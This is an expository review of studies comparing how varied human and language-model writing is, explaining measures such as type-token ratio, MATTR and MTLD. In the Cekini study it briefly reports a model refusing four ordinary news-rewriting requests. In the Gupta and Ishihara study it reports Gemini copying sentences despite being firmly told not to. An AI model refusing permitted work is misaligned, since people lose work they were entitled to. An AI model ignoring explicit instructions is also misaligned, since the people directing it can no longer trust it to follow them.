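# Linguistic variability in human and language-model writing

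## What does it mean to say that writing is varied?

Linguistic variability is the extent to which pieces of writing differ in their words, sentence structures and content. Linguists have long studied how word choice differs between people and how the same person writes differently in a letter and a lab report. Since large language models came into wide use in the early 2020s, researchers have also compared the variability of model-written text with that of human writing, and many conclude that human writing is more varied. But "varied" can refer to several properties, and a collection of texts can have a lot of one and very little of another.

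A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. It assigns a probability to every word that could follow the text so far (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a piece of one). After "She poured herself a cup of", the words "tea" and "coffee" would get high probabilities and "gravel" a very low one. A procedure called decoding then picks one word, the program adds it to the text, and the program repeats the calculation with the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, so the same opening leads to much the same continuation every time. Sampling picks a word at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the continuations differ.

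A base model is trained only to continue text. Chat products use instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests and converse. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, encountered this difference while building a collection of model texts. A base model needed only the start of a text as a prompt, but the instruction-tuned models tended to analyze or summarize the passage unless they were explicitly told to continue it.

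To compare texts by computer, researchers turn each one into numbers. A linguistic feature is any property of a text that a program can count or score. One common word-level feature is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. A syntactic feature is dependency depth, the number of levels in the tree that links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The dog slept", "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" on "slept", which makes three levels; clauses inside clauses add more. To estimate semantic similarity, or how close two sentences are in meaning, a trained model converts each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a program measures how close the two lists are. Zanotto and Aroyehun (2025), in *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts Generated by Humans*, used ten features covering words, syntax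 and meaning. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, used 67, all from the linguist Douglas Biber's 1988 list of word-level and grammatical features.

### Four kinds of variability

*Within-text diversity* is how varied the words, sentences or content are within a single text. A text scores high if it seldom repeats words, or if its sentences differ in structure or content. A high score doesn't show that the text is good. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* that an untrained model producing random tokens could also score high.

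*Between-text spread* is how much the texts in a collection differ from one another. If a hundred essays had equally rich vocabularies and the same mix of long and short sentences, each essay would be diverse, but the spread on these features would be zero. Nieth and colleagues measured spread by putting their 67 features on a common scale and adding up the variances. Zanotto and Aroyehun treated each text as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, found the center of the points, and took the standard deviation of their distances from it. By this measure, texts equally far from the center would have zero spread even if they lay in opposite directions.

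How the collection was produced also matters. Guo and colleagues distinguish the diversity of a model's outputs across many prompts, with one output per prompt, from the diversity of its repeated outputs to the same prompt. A model could give a thousand different answers to a thousand questions and still repeat itself when asked the same question twice.

*Change of style between registers* is another kind of variation. A register, or genre in everyday speech, is the kind of language that goes with a situation, such as conversation, news or academic prose. A writer can shift style sharply from one register to the next while staying uniform within each. In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT adapts its style when asked for a Wikipedia entry rather than a college essay, but its text can still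 be distinguished from human text.

Finally, the *total vocabulary* of a collection is the number of different words in all its texts together. A thousand texts may each repeat very few words and yet all draw on the same two thousand. *Variationist* (2024), which presents a software tool for comparing texts, reports that human answers to a set of questions had almost twice the total vocabulary of early ChatGPT answers to the same questions. The human answers were also about a third longer on average, and longer texts bring in more words, so the comparison overstates the difference by an unknown amount.

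Researchers have not settled on names for measures of diversity. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 188 papers that measure diversity and found about 80 measures under more than 100 names, with some names used for several measures. The survey divides diversity into variety, balance and disparity, a distinction borrowed from ecology and economics. A text's vocabulary has variety if the text uses many different words, balance if it uses them about equally often, and disparity if the words are unlike one another. One of these can increase without the others increasing.

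### Average, spread and complexity

Even with one feature and one kind of text, "more varied" can point in two directions. Take three human texts and three model texts, all invented, with these type-token ratios:

| | First text | Second text | Third text | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Model | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

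The mean is the sum of the three ratios divided by three. The standard deviation measures how far the ratios typically lie from their mean. To calculate it, we subtract the mean from each ratio, square the differences, add them up, divide by the number of texts minus one, and take the square root. For the human texts, the differences are −0.10, 0 and 0.10. Their squares add up to 0.02, half of that is 0.01, and the square root is 0.10. The same steps give a standard deviation of 0.01 for the model texts.

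The average model text has a more diverse vocabulary than the average human text, but the human texts are ten times as spread out. One researcher could correctly report from these six numbers that model text is more varied, meaning that its mean within-text diversity is higher, and another that human text is more varied, meaning that its between-text spread is larger.

Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, gave one essay question to 240 people and to four ChatGPT models, which answered it 30 times each. One measure amounts to the average number of different words in every stretch of 50. GPT-4.5 averaged 44.2, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The people, in eight groups based on education and whether English was their first language, had group averages between 38.3 and 38.7, with standard deviations between 1.6 and 2.1. GPT-4.5's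 essays therefore had more diverse vocabulary on average, but differed less from one another on this measure. Pooling all four models' essays raises the standard deviation to 1.75, not far below the 1.89 for all 240 people, because the models differ from one another. Whether model text looks uniform thus depends partly on whether it comes from one model or several.

Complexity, meaning how elaborate a sentence is, is separate from both. Dependency depth is one measure of it. A text can be complex but monotonous if every sentence nests clauses five deep, or simple but varied if it mixes two-word sentences with longer plain ones. Complexity can itself vary, so people could write simpler sentences than models on average and still differ more from one another in how simple their sentences are. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) reports a similar combination, finding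 human texts more variable than model texts and generally easier to read.

### How the studies work

Comparing a model's recipes with people's novels would mostly measure the difference between the two genres. Researchers therefore match the model and human texts, usually by giving a model a prompt that corresponds to each human text.

One way to compare human and model writing is to have the model continue a human text. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, built collections of human and model texts from the same prompts, with texts ranging from academic articles to podcast transcripts and film scripts. According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), they gave each model 500 words by a human author, asked for the next 500 in the same style, and compared the result with what the author actually wrote next. Milička and colleagues used a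 similar method with 500 samples of British English, keeping roughly 1,500 words of each as the human comparison.

The other way is to describe the text and have the model write it from scratch. Nieth and colleagues did this with details such as an article's title or the topics of a conversation. They object to continuation because the opening passage already shows the model the patterns of the register, so it only has to continue them. That is a fair objection, but a description tells the model much less than the human writer knew about the occasion, which may explain some of the difference in the results. The wording of prompts is a weakness of this literature generally. Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025), in *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, surveyed 44 studies and found that only nine had used more than one prompt. About 57% of the studies had used GPT-3.5, which is now outdated.

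Next, a parser labels each word with its part of speech and links it to the word it depends on, and other programs count the features. Differences in text length can distort these measurements. The type-token ratio falls as a text grows, because words like "the" recur, and *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) warns that no conclusion about diversity is reliable unless it takes length into account. Nieth and colleagues cut all their texts to a little over 400 tokens. The earlier *Human Variability vs. Machine Consistency* (Zanotto and Aroyehun, 2024) compared human texts that averaged 706 tokens with texts from five models that averaged between 187 and 412. It reported that the human texts had more unique words and a lower type-token ratio. Greater length alone would tend to produce both results.

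Human texts differ from one another, so a good study also needs a baseline for ordinary human variation. Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate samples of human texts and measured the distance between them, to see whether a model's texts were farther from human texts than human texts are from each other. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), by the team behind *AI Brown*, scales each difference between human and model text by the variation between two consecutive passages of human writing. It adds that a model would also fail to imitate people if its texts were much more alike than human texts are.

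### Significant differences and large ones

The last step is usually a statistical test. It gives the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as big as the one observed if the two kinds of text did not really differ. Researchers call the difference statistically significant when the p-value is low, usually below 0.05. With more texts, smaller gaps count as significant, and some of these studies have hundreds of thousands of texts. Significance is evidence that a difference exists, but it doesn't measure how big the difference is, which is called the effect size.

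Zanotto and Aroyehun's 2025 study of 467,985 texts measured, among other features, how widely known each text's words are. Human texts averaged 2.27 on this scale, and texts from the chat version of the model Mistral averaged 2.29 or 2.30. The uncertainty in each average was about 0.001, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. Yet about 98% of people know the words in either kind of text, and no reader would notice the difference.

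In the essays that Kendro and colleagues collected, all six measures of vocabulary differed between people and models with p-values below 0.001. The p-values don't reflect how much the effect sizes varied. Effect size here is the share of the variation among essays associated with whether a person or a model wrote them. It was 12.5% for the measure of how many of a text's words have related meanings, and 74.4% for the number of different words. The second figure is partly due to length, because the models wrote much longer essays.

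Zanotto and Aroyehun's 2024 study reports p-values below 0.001 for four features but no effect sizes. Dividing each test statistic by the number of texts minus one gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation in the texts' rank order is associated with their source, whether people or one of the five models. The share is about 16% for the number of unique words and under 2% for syntactic depth. The sources therefore overlap almost completely in depth, although people cite this study, among others, for the view that human sentences are simpler.

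### The two claims

The first claim to examine is that human text is more varied than model text. Zanotto and Aroyehun (2025) found support for it when "varied" means how much texts differ from one another. Other researchers mean diversity within a single text, or something else. The answer can also depend on the feature measured. In *Like a Human?*, a study of scientific writing, Bagdasarov and Alves (2025) found that people varied more in syntax and models more in vocabulary.

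The second claim is that human text is syntactically more complex than model text. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), summarizing earlier research, describes model sentences as "usually simpler", with fewer complex modifiers. The best-known studies suggest the opposite. Zanotto and Aroyehun conclude in both of their papers that human syntax is simpler. Of the five studies in Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey that found a difference in syntactic complexity, four reported that model text was more complex, and the fifth did not give a direction.

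## Do human texts differ from one another more than model texts do?

In most published comparisons, human texts differ from one another more than model texts do, often by a wide margin. But nearly all of these studies compare many human authors with one model at a time, and texts by many authors can vary more than texts by a single writer even if each author is quite consistent.

### 250 features on a flat plot

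*Human Variability vs. Machine Consistency*, a 2024 paper by Zanotto and Aroyehun, concludes that human texts vary more than model texts. The study used 71,027 English texts from a public collection built for a contest in detecting model text. People and each of five models, all now long out of date, contributed about 3,000 texts in each of four domains: Wikipedia articles, how-to guides from WikiHow, posts from the discussion site Reddit, and abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers. The human and model texts matched in topic. To produce a Wikipedia article, for example, a model received the title of a real one.

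Software scored every text on 247 features, including the number of different words, the number of adjectives and the scores from several readability formulas. Zanotto and Aroyehun added measures of syntactic depth, emotional content and the difference in meaning between a text's sentences. Each text is then a point in a 250-dimensional space.

Many of those dimensions overlap, since a text with more words also tends to have more nouns and verbs. *Principal component analysis* uses this overlap to summarize the features with fewer numbers. It finds the direction in which the points spread out most, called the first principal component. A text's position along it is a weighted sum of all its feature scores. The second component is the direction at a right angle to the first with the most remaining spread. Keeping only these two reduces 250 numbers per text to two, which fit on a flat plot.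 Here the two components accounted for 18.82% and 8.92% of the total variance, so the plot leaves out nearly three quarters of the variation among the texts.

Zanotto and Aroyehun located the center of each source's texts in each domain and scored the spread from the texts' distances to that center:

| Source | Wikipedia | WikiHow | Reddit | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 296.75 | 167.20 | 50.67 | 4.70 |
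| ChatGPT | 4.72 | 17.71 | 7.70 | 1.64 |
| Cohere | 16.71 | 13.35 | 12.65 | 4.30 |
| GPT-3.5 (davinci) | 6.47 | 23.66 | 6.60 | 4.19 |
| BLOOMz | 25.66 | 25.00 | 14.23 | 9.74 |
| Dolly | 34.57 | 33.69 | 12.94 | 9.10 |

On Wikipedia the human score is about 63 times ChatGPT's, and humans also clearly lead on WikiHow and Reddit. On arXiv abstracts, however, the human score is close to those of Cohere and davinci, and only about half those of BLOOMz and Dolly.

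The factor of 63 probably exaggerates the difference. Zanotto and Aroyehun don't say whether they averaged the distances or their squares. If they first put the features on a common scale, as is usual, the larger scores are too high to be averages of unsquared distances. Taking square roots would reduce the ratio to about eight. Many of the features are also raw totals, so a collection of short and long articles scores high partly because their lengths differ.

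### Ten features and 34 model settings

In their 2025 study of 467,985 texts, Zanotto and Aroyehun extended the comparison to eight domains: abstracts, books, news, poetry, recipes, Reddit posts, reviews and Wikipedia. Their collection pairs each of 13,371 human texts with counterparts by eleven models. Every model used both greedy decoding and sampling, and some also used each method with a penalty for repeating words, giving 34 combinations of model and setting.

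They measure a source's spread as the standard deviation of its texts' distances from the *centroid*, the point whose coordinates are the averages of the ten features. The distances are Euclidean (straight-line), so each one is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the text's ten feature values and those averages.

In an invented example, three texts average 20, 23 and 26 words per sentence and have dependency depths of 4, 8 and 12. Their centroid is at 23 words and a depth of 8. The first text differs from the centroid by 3 words and 4 levels of depth, so its distance is the square root of 9 + 16, or 5. The second text is at the centroid, and the third is also 5 away. The standard deviation of the three distances is about 2.9. If we drop the second text, the standard deviation falls to zero, although the other two texts are as far apart as before.

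In the charts that Zanotto and Aroyehun drew from these scores, human texts vary more than model texts, and the newer models have similar scores to one another. They published the scores only as charts, but their table of feature averages permits a partial check. It gives a standard error for each average, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of texts. Multiplying by the square root of 13,371, about 116, recovers the standard deviation. Here are the results for three features and five of the 35 sources:

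| Source | Text length (words) | Sentence length (words) | Dependency depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 320 | 15.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4, sampling | 94 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| ChatGPT, sampling | 111 | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat, sampling | 63 | 16.2 | 1.6 |
| GPT-2, greedy | 78 | 109 | 28 |

Human texts vary in length more than twice as much as texts from any of the 34 model settings. Their sentence length varies far more than GPT-4's but about as much as Llama 2 Chat's. GPT-2's huge figures come from a malfunction under greedy decoding, where it gets stuck repeating itself and its "sentences" average 80 words. Human texts are therefore consistently more varied in text length, but for the other two features this holds only against some models. This matters because Zanotto and Aroyehun don't mention putting the features on a common scale before computing distances, and without that step text length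 would outweigh the other nine features.

The similar variability scores of newer models don't by themselves show that model writing is becoming homogeneous, though Zanotto and Aroyehun interpret them as a sign that it is. If one model's sentences ranged from 10 to 20 words and another's from 20 to 30, the two would be equally variable without being alike. The newest of the eleven models also date from 2023. When Zanotto and Aroyehun measured spread with style embeddings instead, the chat models varied about as much as people.

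Both papers suggest that people's writing varies more in genres that give them more freedom. This fits the arXiv abstracts and the poems in the second study, which were the most varied human texts. Wikipedia is harder to explain this way. The 2024 paper lists it among the less constrained domains, but the 2025 paper refers to its "very rigid genre-specific constraints".

### Short stories and their commonest words

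O'Sullivan (2025), in *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Literary scholars often use stylometry, the statistical study of style, to work out who wrote a disputed text. O'Sullivan applied it to a collection of short stories compiled by the researcher Nina Beguš: 250 by online crowdworkers, 80 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 50 by Llama 3 70B. Each story responded to one of two prompts, in which a human creates an artificial human and either the creator or someone else falls in love with it. The crowdworkers had to write between 150 and 500 words.

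O'Sullivan's measure, *Burrows' Delta*, uses only the most frequent words in the collection, in this case the top 100. Most of these are words like "the" and "of", which carry little information about a story's subject. For each word, the method calculates its share of each story and how many standard deviations that share is above or below the average across stories. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of the average story, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A story with 6% scores 1, a story with 4% scores −1, and the difference between them is 2. Delta is the average size of this difference over all 100 words, so two stories with a low Delta are similar in style.

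O'Sullivan showed the results as a tree that joins the most similar stories first, and as a scatter plot that places similar stories close together. In both, each model's stories form a tight cluster, and GPT-4's is tighter than GPT-3.5's. The human stories are more spread out, and a few GPT-3.5 stories fall among them.

O'Sullivan judged how tight the clusters were from the plots and gave no figure for the spread within each group, so the size of the difference is unknown. The stories are also short for this method. A word that makes up 0.5% of normal prose should appear once or twice in 300 words, but whether it appears once, twice or never is largely chance. This chance variation increases the measured differences between stories, especially shorter ones.

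### One model against many authors

In all three studies, the human texts come from a crowd and each model's texts come from one source. The spread of a crowd's texts has two parts. Each person's texts differ from one another, and people also differ in their habits. If everyone contributes the same number of texts, the two parts add up exactly:

total variance = average variance within each author's texts + variance of the authors' averages

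If the average sentence length of each person's texts varies with a standard deviation of 3 words, and people's personal averages vary with a standard deviation of 4, the total variance is 9 + 16 = 25, so the standard deviation across everyone's texts is 5. A model with a standard deviation of 3 would look much less varied than people as a group, although it varies exactly as much as each person does.

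Figures from *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) allow a rough estimate of the second part, the variance due to differences between writers. The study compared product reviews by 2,144 Amazon reviewers using LUAR, a program trained to give texts by the same author similar embeddings. The average distance was 0.1967 between two reviews by the same person and 0.3713 between reviews by different people. Only the first part of the variance contributes to the distance between one person's reviews, while both parts contribute to the distance between different people's reviews. Dividing the two distances suggests that a typical reviewer shows about 53% of the crowd's variance, with differences between reviewers accounting for the rest. These differences would probably account for a smaller share of the variance in a feature like sentence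 length, since LUAR's developers designed it to pick up what distinguishes one author from another.

Zanotto and Aroyehun attribute the greater variation of human texts to individual style. They acknowledge that their data don't identify the authors, so they can't separate style differences between people from variation within each person's writing. Their earlier table suggests that having many authors isn't enough to produce a large spread. The roughly 3,000 human arXiv abstracts must come from a great many scientists, yet they vary hardly more than those written by davinci alone.

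Comparing one model with many authors is a poor way to find out whether a model is less flexible than a person. But the comparison is relevant if thousands of people start to have the same model write for them, because one source then replaces many. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that warnings about a loss of human creativity are claims about this kind of replacement. To test them, researchers need to know how much people's answers to the same prompts vary.

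A fair study would compare many texts by one person with many texts by one model, on the same range of topics. Alternatively, it could compare texts by many people with texts by many models, or with texts by one model writing as many different people. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) gave 60 people and 60 models the same five-sentence story task.

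### One person against one model

*Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) compared writing by four famous people with writing by three models from 2024. Alsadhan collected 300 poems each by Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth, and had every model write 300 poems in each poet's style on themes from the originals. Whitman's whole set had a type-token ratio of 0.115, compared with 0.102 for GPT-4o's imitations, 0.082 for Gemini 1.5 Pro's and 0.054 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The order was the same for Wordsworth, whose set had a ratio of 0.110, compared with 0.090, 0.078 and 0.052 for the imitations. Length can't explain why Claude's sets had the lowest ratios, because they contained the fewest words, which should have raised their ratios.

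Alsadhan also compared tweets by Donald Trump and Barack Obama with model imitations. The gap is much wider than for the poems, with a ratio of about 0.09 for each politician and at most 0.028 for any model. But the models wrote only about economics and health care, while the real tweets were not limited to those topics. The poems are therefore the better test, though two great poets are not typical writers, and the ratio measures total vocabulary rather than how much one poem differs from the next.

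Ordinary writers appear in Sawant (2026), in *PersonalBench*, which uses posts that 50 bloggers wrote between 1999 and 2004. The model Qwen 3 32B received neutral summaries of real posts and wrote its own versions. In a control condition it knew nothing about the blogger. In the other conditions it received sample posts, a description of the blogger's style, or samples alongside posts by other people whose styles it should avoid. Sawant then measured similarity with LUAR, pooling five posts at a time:

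| Texts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same blogger | 0.756 |
| Different bloggers | 0.626 |
| Qwen, same blogger as target | 0.932 |
| Qwen, different bloggers as targets | 0.858 |

Qwen's posts imitating 50 different bloggers were more alike than the posts of a single blogger. This is good evidence that human texts don't vary more only because they come from many people while the model texts come from one model. The imitations did differ in consistent ways. LUAR would rate a pair of Qwen texts imitating the same blogger as more similar than a pair imitating different bloggers about 92% of the time. But the differences were small compared with those between real people.

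There are two reasons for caution. A blogger's posts could span years and many moods, whereas Qwen produced all its posts in about a day. LUAR also learned from Reddit posts, so it may be more sensitive to the ways people differ than to the ways model texts differ.

### One model in many guises

Larger and newer models may come closer to human variability. In a second experiment, Gupta and Ishihara had six models from late 2025 imitate 100 of the Amazon reviewers, chosen for their consistent styles. A model read three reviews by one person and then had to review a different kind of product in the same style. Each model wrote 400 reviews. On a plot of all the texts, those by GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro spread about as widely as the human reviews. Those by Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek 3.2 were more tightly packed.

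The plot is weaker evidence than a measured distance would be. Gupta and Ishihara drew it with t-SNE, which keeps similar texts near each other but can shrink or stretch whole clusters, so two groups that look equally wide may not be. Some of the variety in Gemini's text also came from copying. With a simple prompt, Gemini reused 743 sentences word for word from the reviews it was given, and it still reused 690 when firmly told not to copy. Real reviewers repeated themselves far less. The researchers found 58 identical sentences when they compared one half of each person's reviews with the other half.

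GPT 5.2 hardly copied at all, so copying doesn't explain why its style varied so much from one imitation to the next. Yet its imitations didn't sound much like the people it was imitating. Their average distance from the target's own reviews was 0.449, more than the 0.3713 between two reviewers picked at random.

### Many people against many models

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models, each from a different company. One test asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a fork. Another asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each suggested by the one before. The third asks for ten words that have as little as possible to do with one another. Wenger and Kenett measured how far apart the responses were in meaning, comparing each person with every other person and each model with every other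 model:

| Test | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.738 | 0.459 |
| Chain of words | 0.835 | 0.534 |
| Unrelated words | 0.819 | 0.665 |

On the first test, the models' answers had an average originality of 0.711, slightly above the human 0.696, but the models tended to come up with the same original ideas. The gap in spread between people and models remained when Wenger and Kenett looked only at one-word answers (0.850 for people and 0.708 for models), so it isn't an effect of phrasing. Telling the models to be as novel and bold as possible, and offering them $200 for the top score, raised their spread on the first test from 0.459 to 0.576, still well short of the human figure.

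This is the most direct comparison of many people with many models, and the people's responses clearly differ more from one another. But the responses are lists of words and short phrases, and the distances between them reflect their content, so seven models that all suggest using a fork as a comb could still write very different prose.

Human texts differ from one another more than model texts do in some respects, but models also differ from each other. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) argue in *Beyond "AI Language"* that each model has something like an idiolect, one person's variety of a language. Among the 2026 models they examined, the frequency of contractions such as "don't" ranged from just over 1,200 per million words to more than 30,000. A collection of texts from several of these models will therefore vary widely in its use of contractions, even if each model is consistent. The same effect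 appeared on a smaller scale in the essays that Kendro and colleagues collected, where four ChatGPT models together varied almost as much as the human writers on one measure of vocabulary.

Sawant's results suggest a limit to how much pooling can achieve. When a second model, GLM-4 32B, imitated some of the same bloggers, its posts had an average similarity of 0.753 to Qwen's. Although the two models come from different companies, their posts were about as similar as two sets of posts by one blogger, and more similar than posts by two different bloggers.

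Schaeffer and colleagues measured diversity separately within each model's answers, between models, and across the whole pool. They asked 15 models to write metaphors about 12 topics, 50 times each. Of the answers about time, 80.5% involved a river. When the researchers told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the number of independent directions in which the pooled answers varied rose, by one estimate, from 13.8 to 44.8. A model's diversity therefore depends on the prompt. However, the number of distinct ideas barely changed, so much of the gain may be in how the answers were worded.

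Schaeffer and colleagues mainly criticise a widely discussed 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, which described language models as an "Artificial Hivemind". Jiang and colleagues treated answers as convergent when their similarity exceeded 0.8, and compared this with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which is about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues object that any two sensible answers to the same question will easily exceed 0.11. Even when they picked out model answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Some convergence remained, since the original paper's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these. But people also repeat one another's ideas, and have compared time to a river since antiquity, so without human answers to the same prompts, nobody can say whether the models are unusually uniform.

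Human answers written without a language model have become hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues abandoned a small pilot with crowdworkers because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions. Wenger and Kenett faced the same risk, so they compared their participants with people who had taken the tests in person before chatbots were common. The older answers were somewhat more varied on one test and somewhat less varied on the other two, so hidden chatbot use probably did not distort the human results much.

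## Do people use a more varied vocabulary?

When researchers correct for length, they mostly find that recent models repeat words less often within a single text than people do. Across a large collection of texts, though, people use far more distinct words than models do.

Older research mostly found that people use a more varied vocabulary than models. Terčon and Dobrovoljc list seven studies that found much lower *lexical diversity*, or variety of vocabulary, in model text, and two that found it higher. Five of the seven came out in 2023, so the models they tested are long out of date.

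### How to measure vocabulary

The sentence "The cat saw the dog and the dog saw me" is enough to show how the main measures work. It has ten words but only six different ones, because "the" occurs three times and "dog" and "saw" twice each.

Its *type-token ratio*, the number of different words (V) over the total (N), is therefore:

V / N = 6 / 10 = 0.6

As a text gets longer, its vocabulary grows more slowly than its length. Linguists describe this with Heaps' law, which *Quadratic Term Correction on Heaps' Law* (2025) states as follows, with c a constant and the exponent α below 1:

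V = c × N^α

Dividing both sides by N gives a type-token ratio of c × N^(α − 1), which falls as N increases. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026), which applies the law to recipes, gives a typical α of between 0.4 and 0.6. If α is 0.5, a text four times as long has twice as many different words, so its type-token ratio is half as large. The law is only approximate because α changes with text length.

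The *moving-average type-token ratio* (MATTR) avoids this problem by using a window of fixed length. A program calculates the ratio for the first 50 words, moves the window one word, repeats this until the end of the text, and averages the results. With a window of five words, the example sentence has six windows, which contain 4, 5, 4, 3, 4 and 5 different words. The average is 4.17 out of 5, or 0.83. With a 50-word window, the method can't detect a word that recurs 200 words later.

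The *measure of textual lexical diversity* (MTLD) shows how long a text can go on before it becomes repetitive. A program reads the text word by word, updating the type-token ratio until it drops below a threshold, usually 0.72. It then records the number of words in that stretch and starts again from the next word. In the example, the ratio is 5/6, or 0.83, after "and", and 5/7, or 0.71, after the third "the", so the first stretch is seven words long. MTLD, as defined in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025), is roughly the average length of these stretches.

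*Simpson's index* is based on the chance that two words picked at random from a text are the same. This chance is the sum of p² over all the different words, where p is the share of the text that a word makes up. For the example, it is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.20. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, subtract it from 1, so a higher score (here 0.80) means more diversity. But *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* uses the chance itself, so a higher score means less diversity. *Entropy*, the sum of −p × ln(p), always rises with diversity and gives more weight to rare words.

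Finally, researchers count *distinct n-grams*, where an n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. The example contains nine two-word sequences but only eight different ones, because "the dog" occurs twice, so the distinct share is 8/9, or 0.89. For single words, this measure is the type-token ratio, and it has the same problem with length.

### One essay question, 240 people and four models

The essay study by Kendro and colleagues is the most detailed comparison of vocabulary within single texts. It compared essays by 240 people with essays by four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and o4-mini). The task, taken from an old English-language exam, was to discuss in at least 250 words whether broad knowledge of many subjects is better than specializing in one. The people ranged from high school graduates to people with doctorates, and half spoke English as their first language.

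Kendro and colleagues divided lexical diversity into several dimensions and measured six of them. They counted all forms of a word, such as "run" and "running", as one word.

| Dimension | What the score counts | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Words in the essay | 273 | 466 |
| Abundance | Different words in the essay | 131 | 249 |
| Variety | Different words per 50 (MATTR) | 38.49 | 42.99 |
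| Evenness | How equally the essay uses its words | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Disparity | Words that share a meaning | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Dispersion | Repeats within 20 words (lower is more diverse) | 16.39 | 6.87 |

Kendro and colleagues conclude that the model essays were more diverse on all six measures, but some of these measures are better evidence than others. Volume is the length of the essay, and abundance rises with length. Their disparity score goes up when an essay contains more synonyms, which they treat as a sign of diversity. In the usual sense of disparity, borrowed from ecology, synonyms lower it because they make the words in a text more alike. The models and the people differed only slightly on this score anyway. The best evidence comes from variety and dispersion. In a typical stretch of 50 words, the models used 43 different words and the people used between 38 and 39. The models were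 also much less likely to repeat a word soon after using it.

The two newest models were the furthest from people. The type-token ratios in this table come from dividing the average number of different words by the average length:

| Writer | Words | Different words | Type-token ratio | Different words per 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 273 | 131 | 0.48 | 38.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 468 | 213 | 0.46 | 41.3 |
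| GPT-4 | 543 | 263 | 0.49 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 350 | 207 | 0.59 | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 501 | 313 | 0.63 | 45.0 |

GPT-3.5 has a slightly less varied vocabulary than people when measured by the plain type-token ratio, but a more varied one when measured by MATTR, which corrects for text length. Its essays were 70% longer than the human ones, which lowers its plain ratio. GPT-4.5 and o4-mini have higher plain ratios than people even though their essays are also longer, so their results don't depend on the correction.

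Kendro and colleagues also trained a program to distinguish human essays from model essays using only the four measures that don't depend on length. It labeled 70 of 72 essays correctly. The same method failed to identify which people spoke English as a first language (44% correct, against 50% for guessing) or how much education they had (26%, against 25% for guessing). On these measures, people with doctorates write much more like people who finished high school than like any of the models.

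These results all come from one question. The participants earned a flat fee, so they had a reason to finish quickly, and Kendro and colleagues suggest that spending more time on a text may make its vocabulary more diverse. Professional writers might use a more varied vocabulary than these participants did.

### Journalists, office workers and newer models

People apparently use a less varied vocabulary than a recent model. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite ten news articles by each of 50 authors in its own words, without adding or omitting any facts. The model refused four of the 500. For the other 496, average MTLD, a measure of lexical diversity, rose from 103 in the originals to 135 in the rewrites, and the average increase per article was 31.83%. The rewrites were almost as long as the originals (496 words against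 511) and covered the same events, so neither length nor subject is a likely explanation. The design somewhat favors the model, because anyone who rewrites a finished article can remove its repetitions.

*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) tested 18 models from eleven developers on everyday tasks such as declining a discount or reporting a delay. It compared the MTLD of the models' emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat messages with that of older human texts of the same kinds. Every model scored above the human average in all four. The comparison is most reliable for emails, where the human and model texts were similar in length. Emails by employees of the energy company Enron averaged 101.5, while the models' averages ranged from 107.3 (GPT-5.4 Mini) to 149.8 (Grok 4.5). The comparison is less reliable for social posts and chat, because MTLD needs at least 20 words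 and many of the human messages were shorter. The human texts also weren't written for the same tasks.

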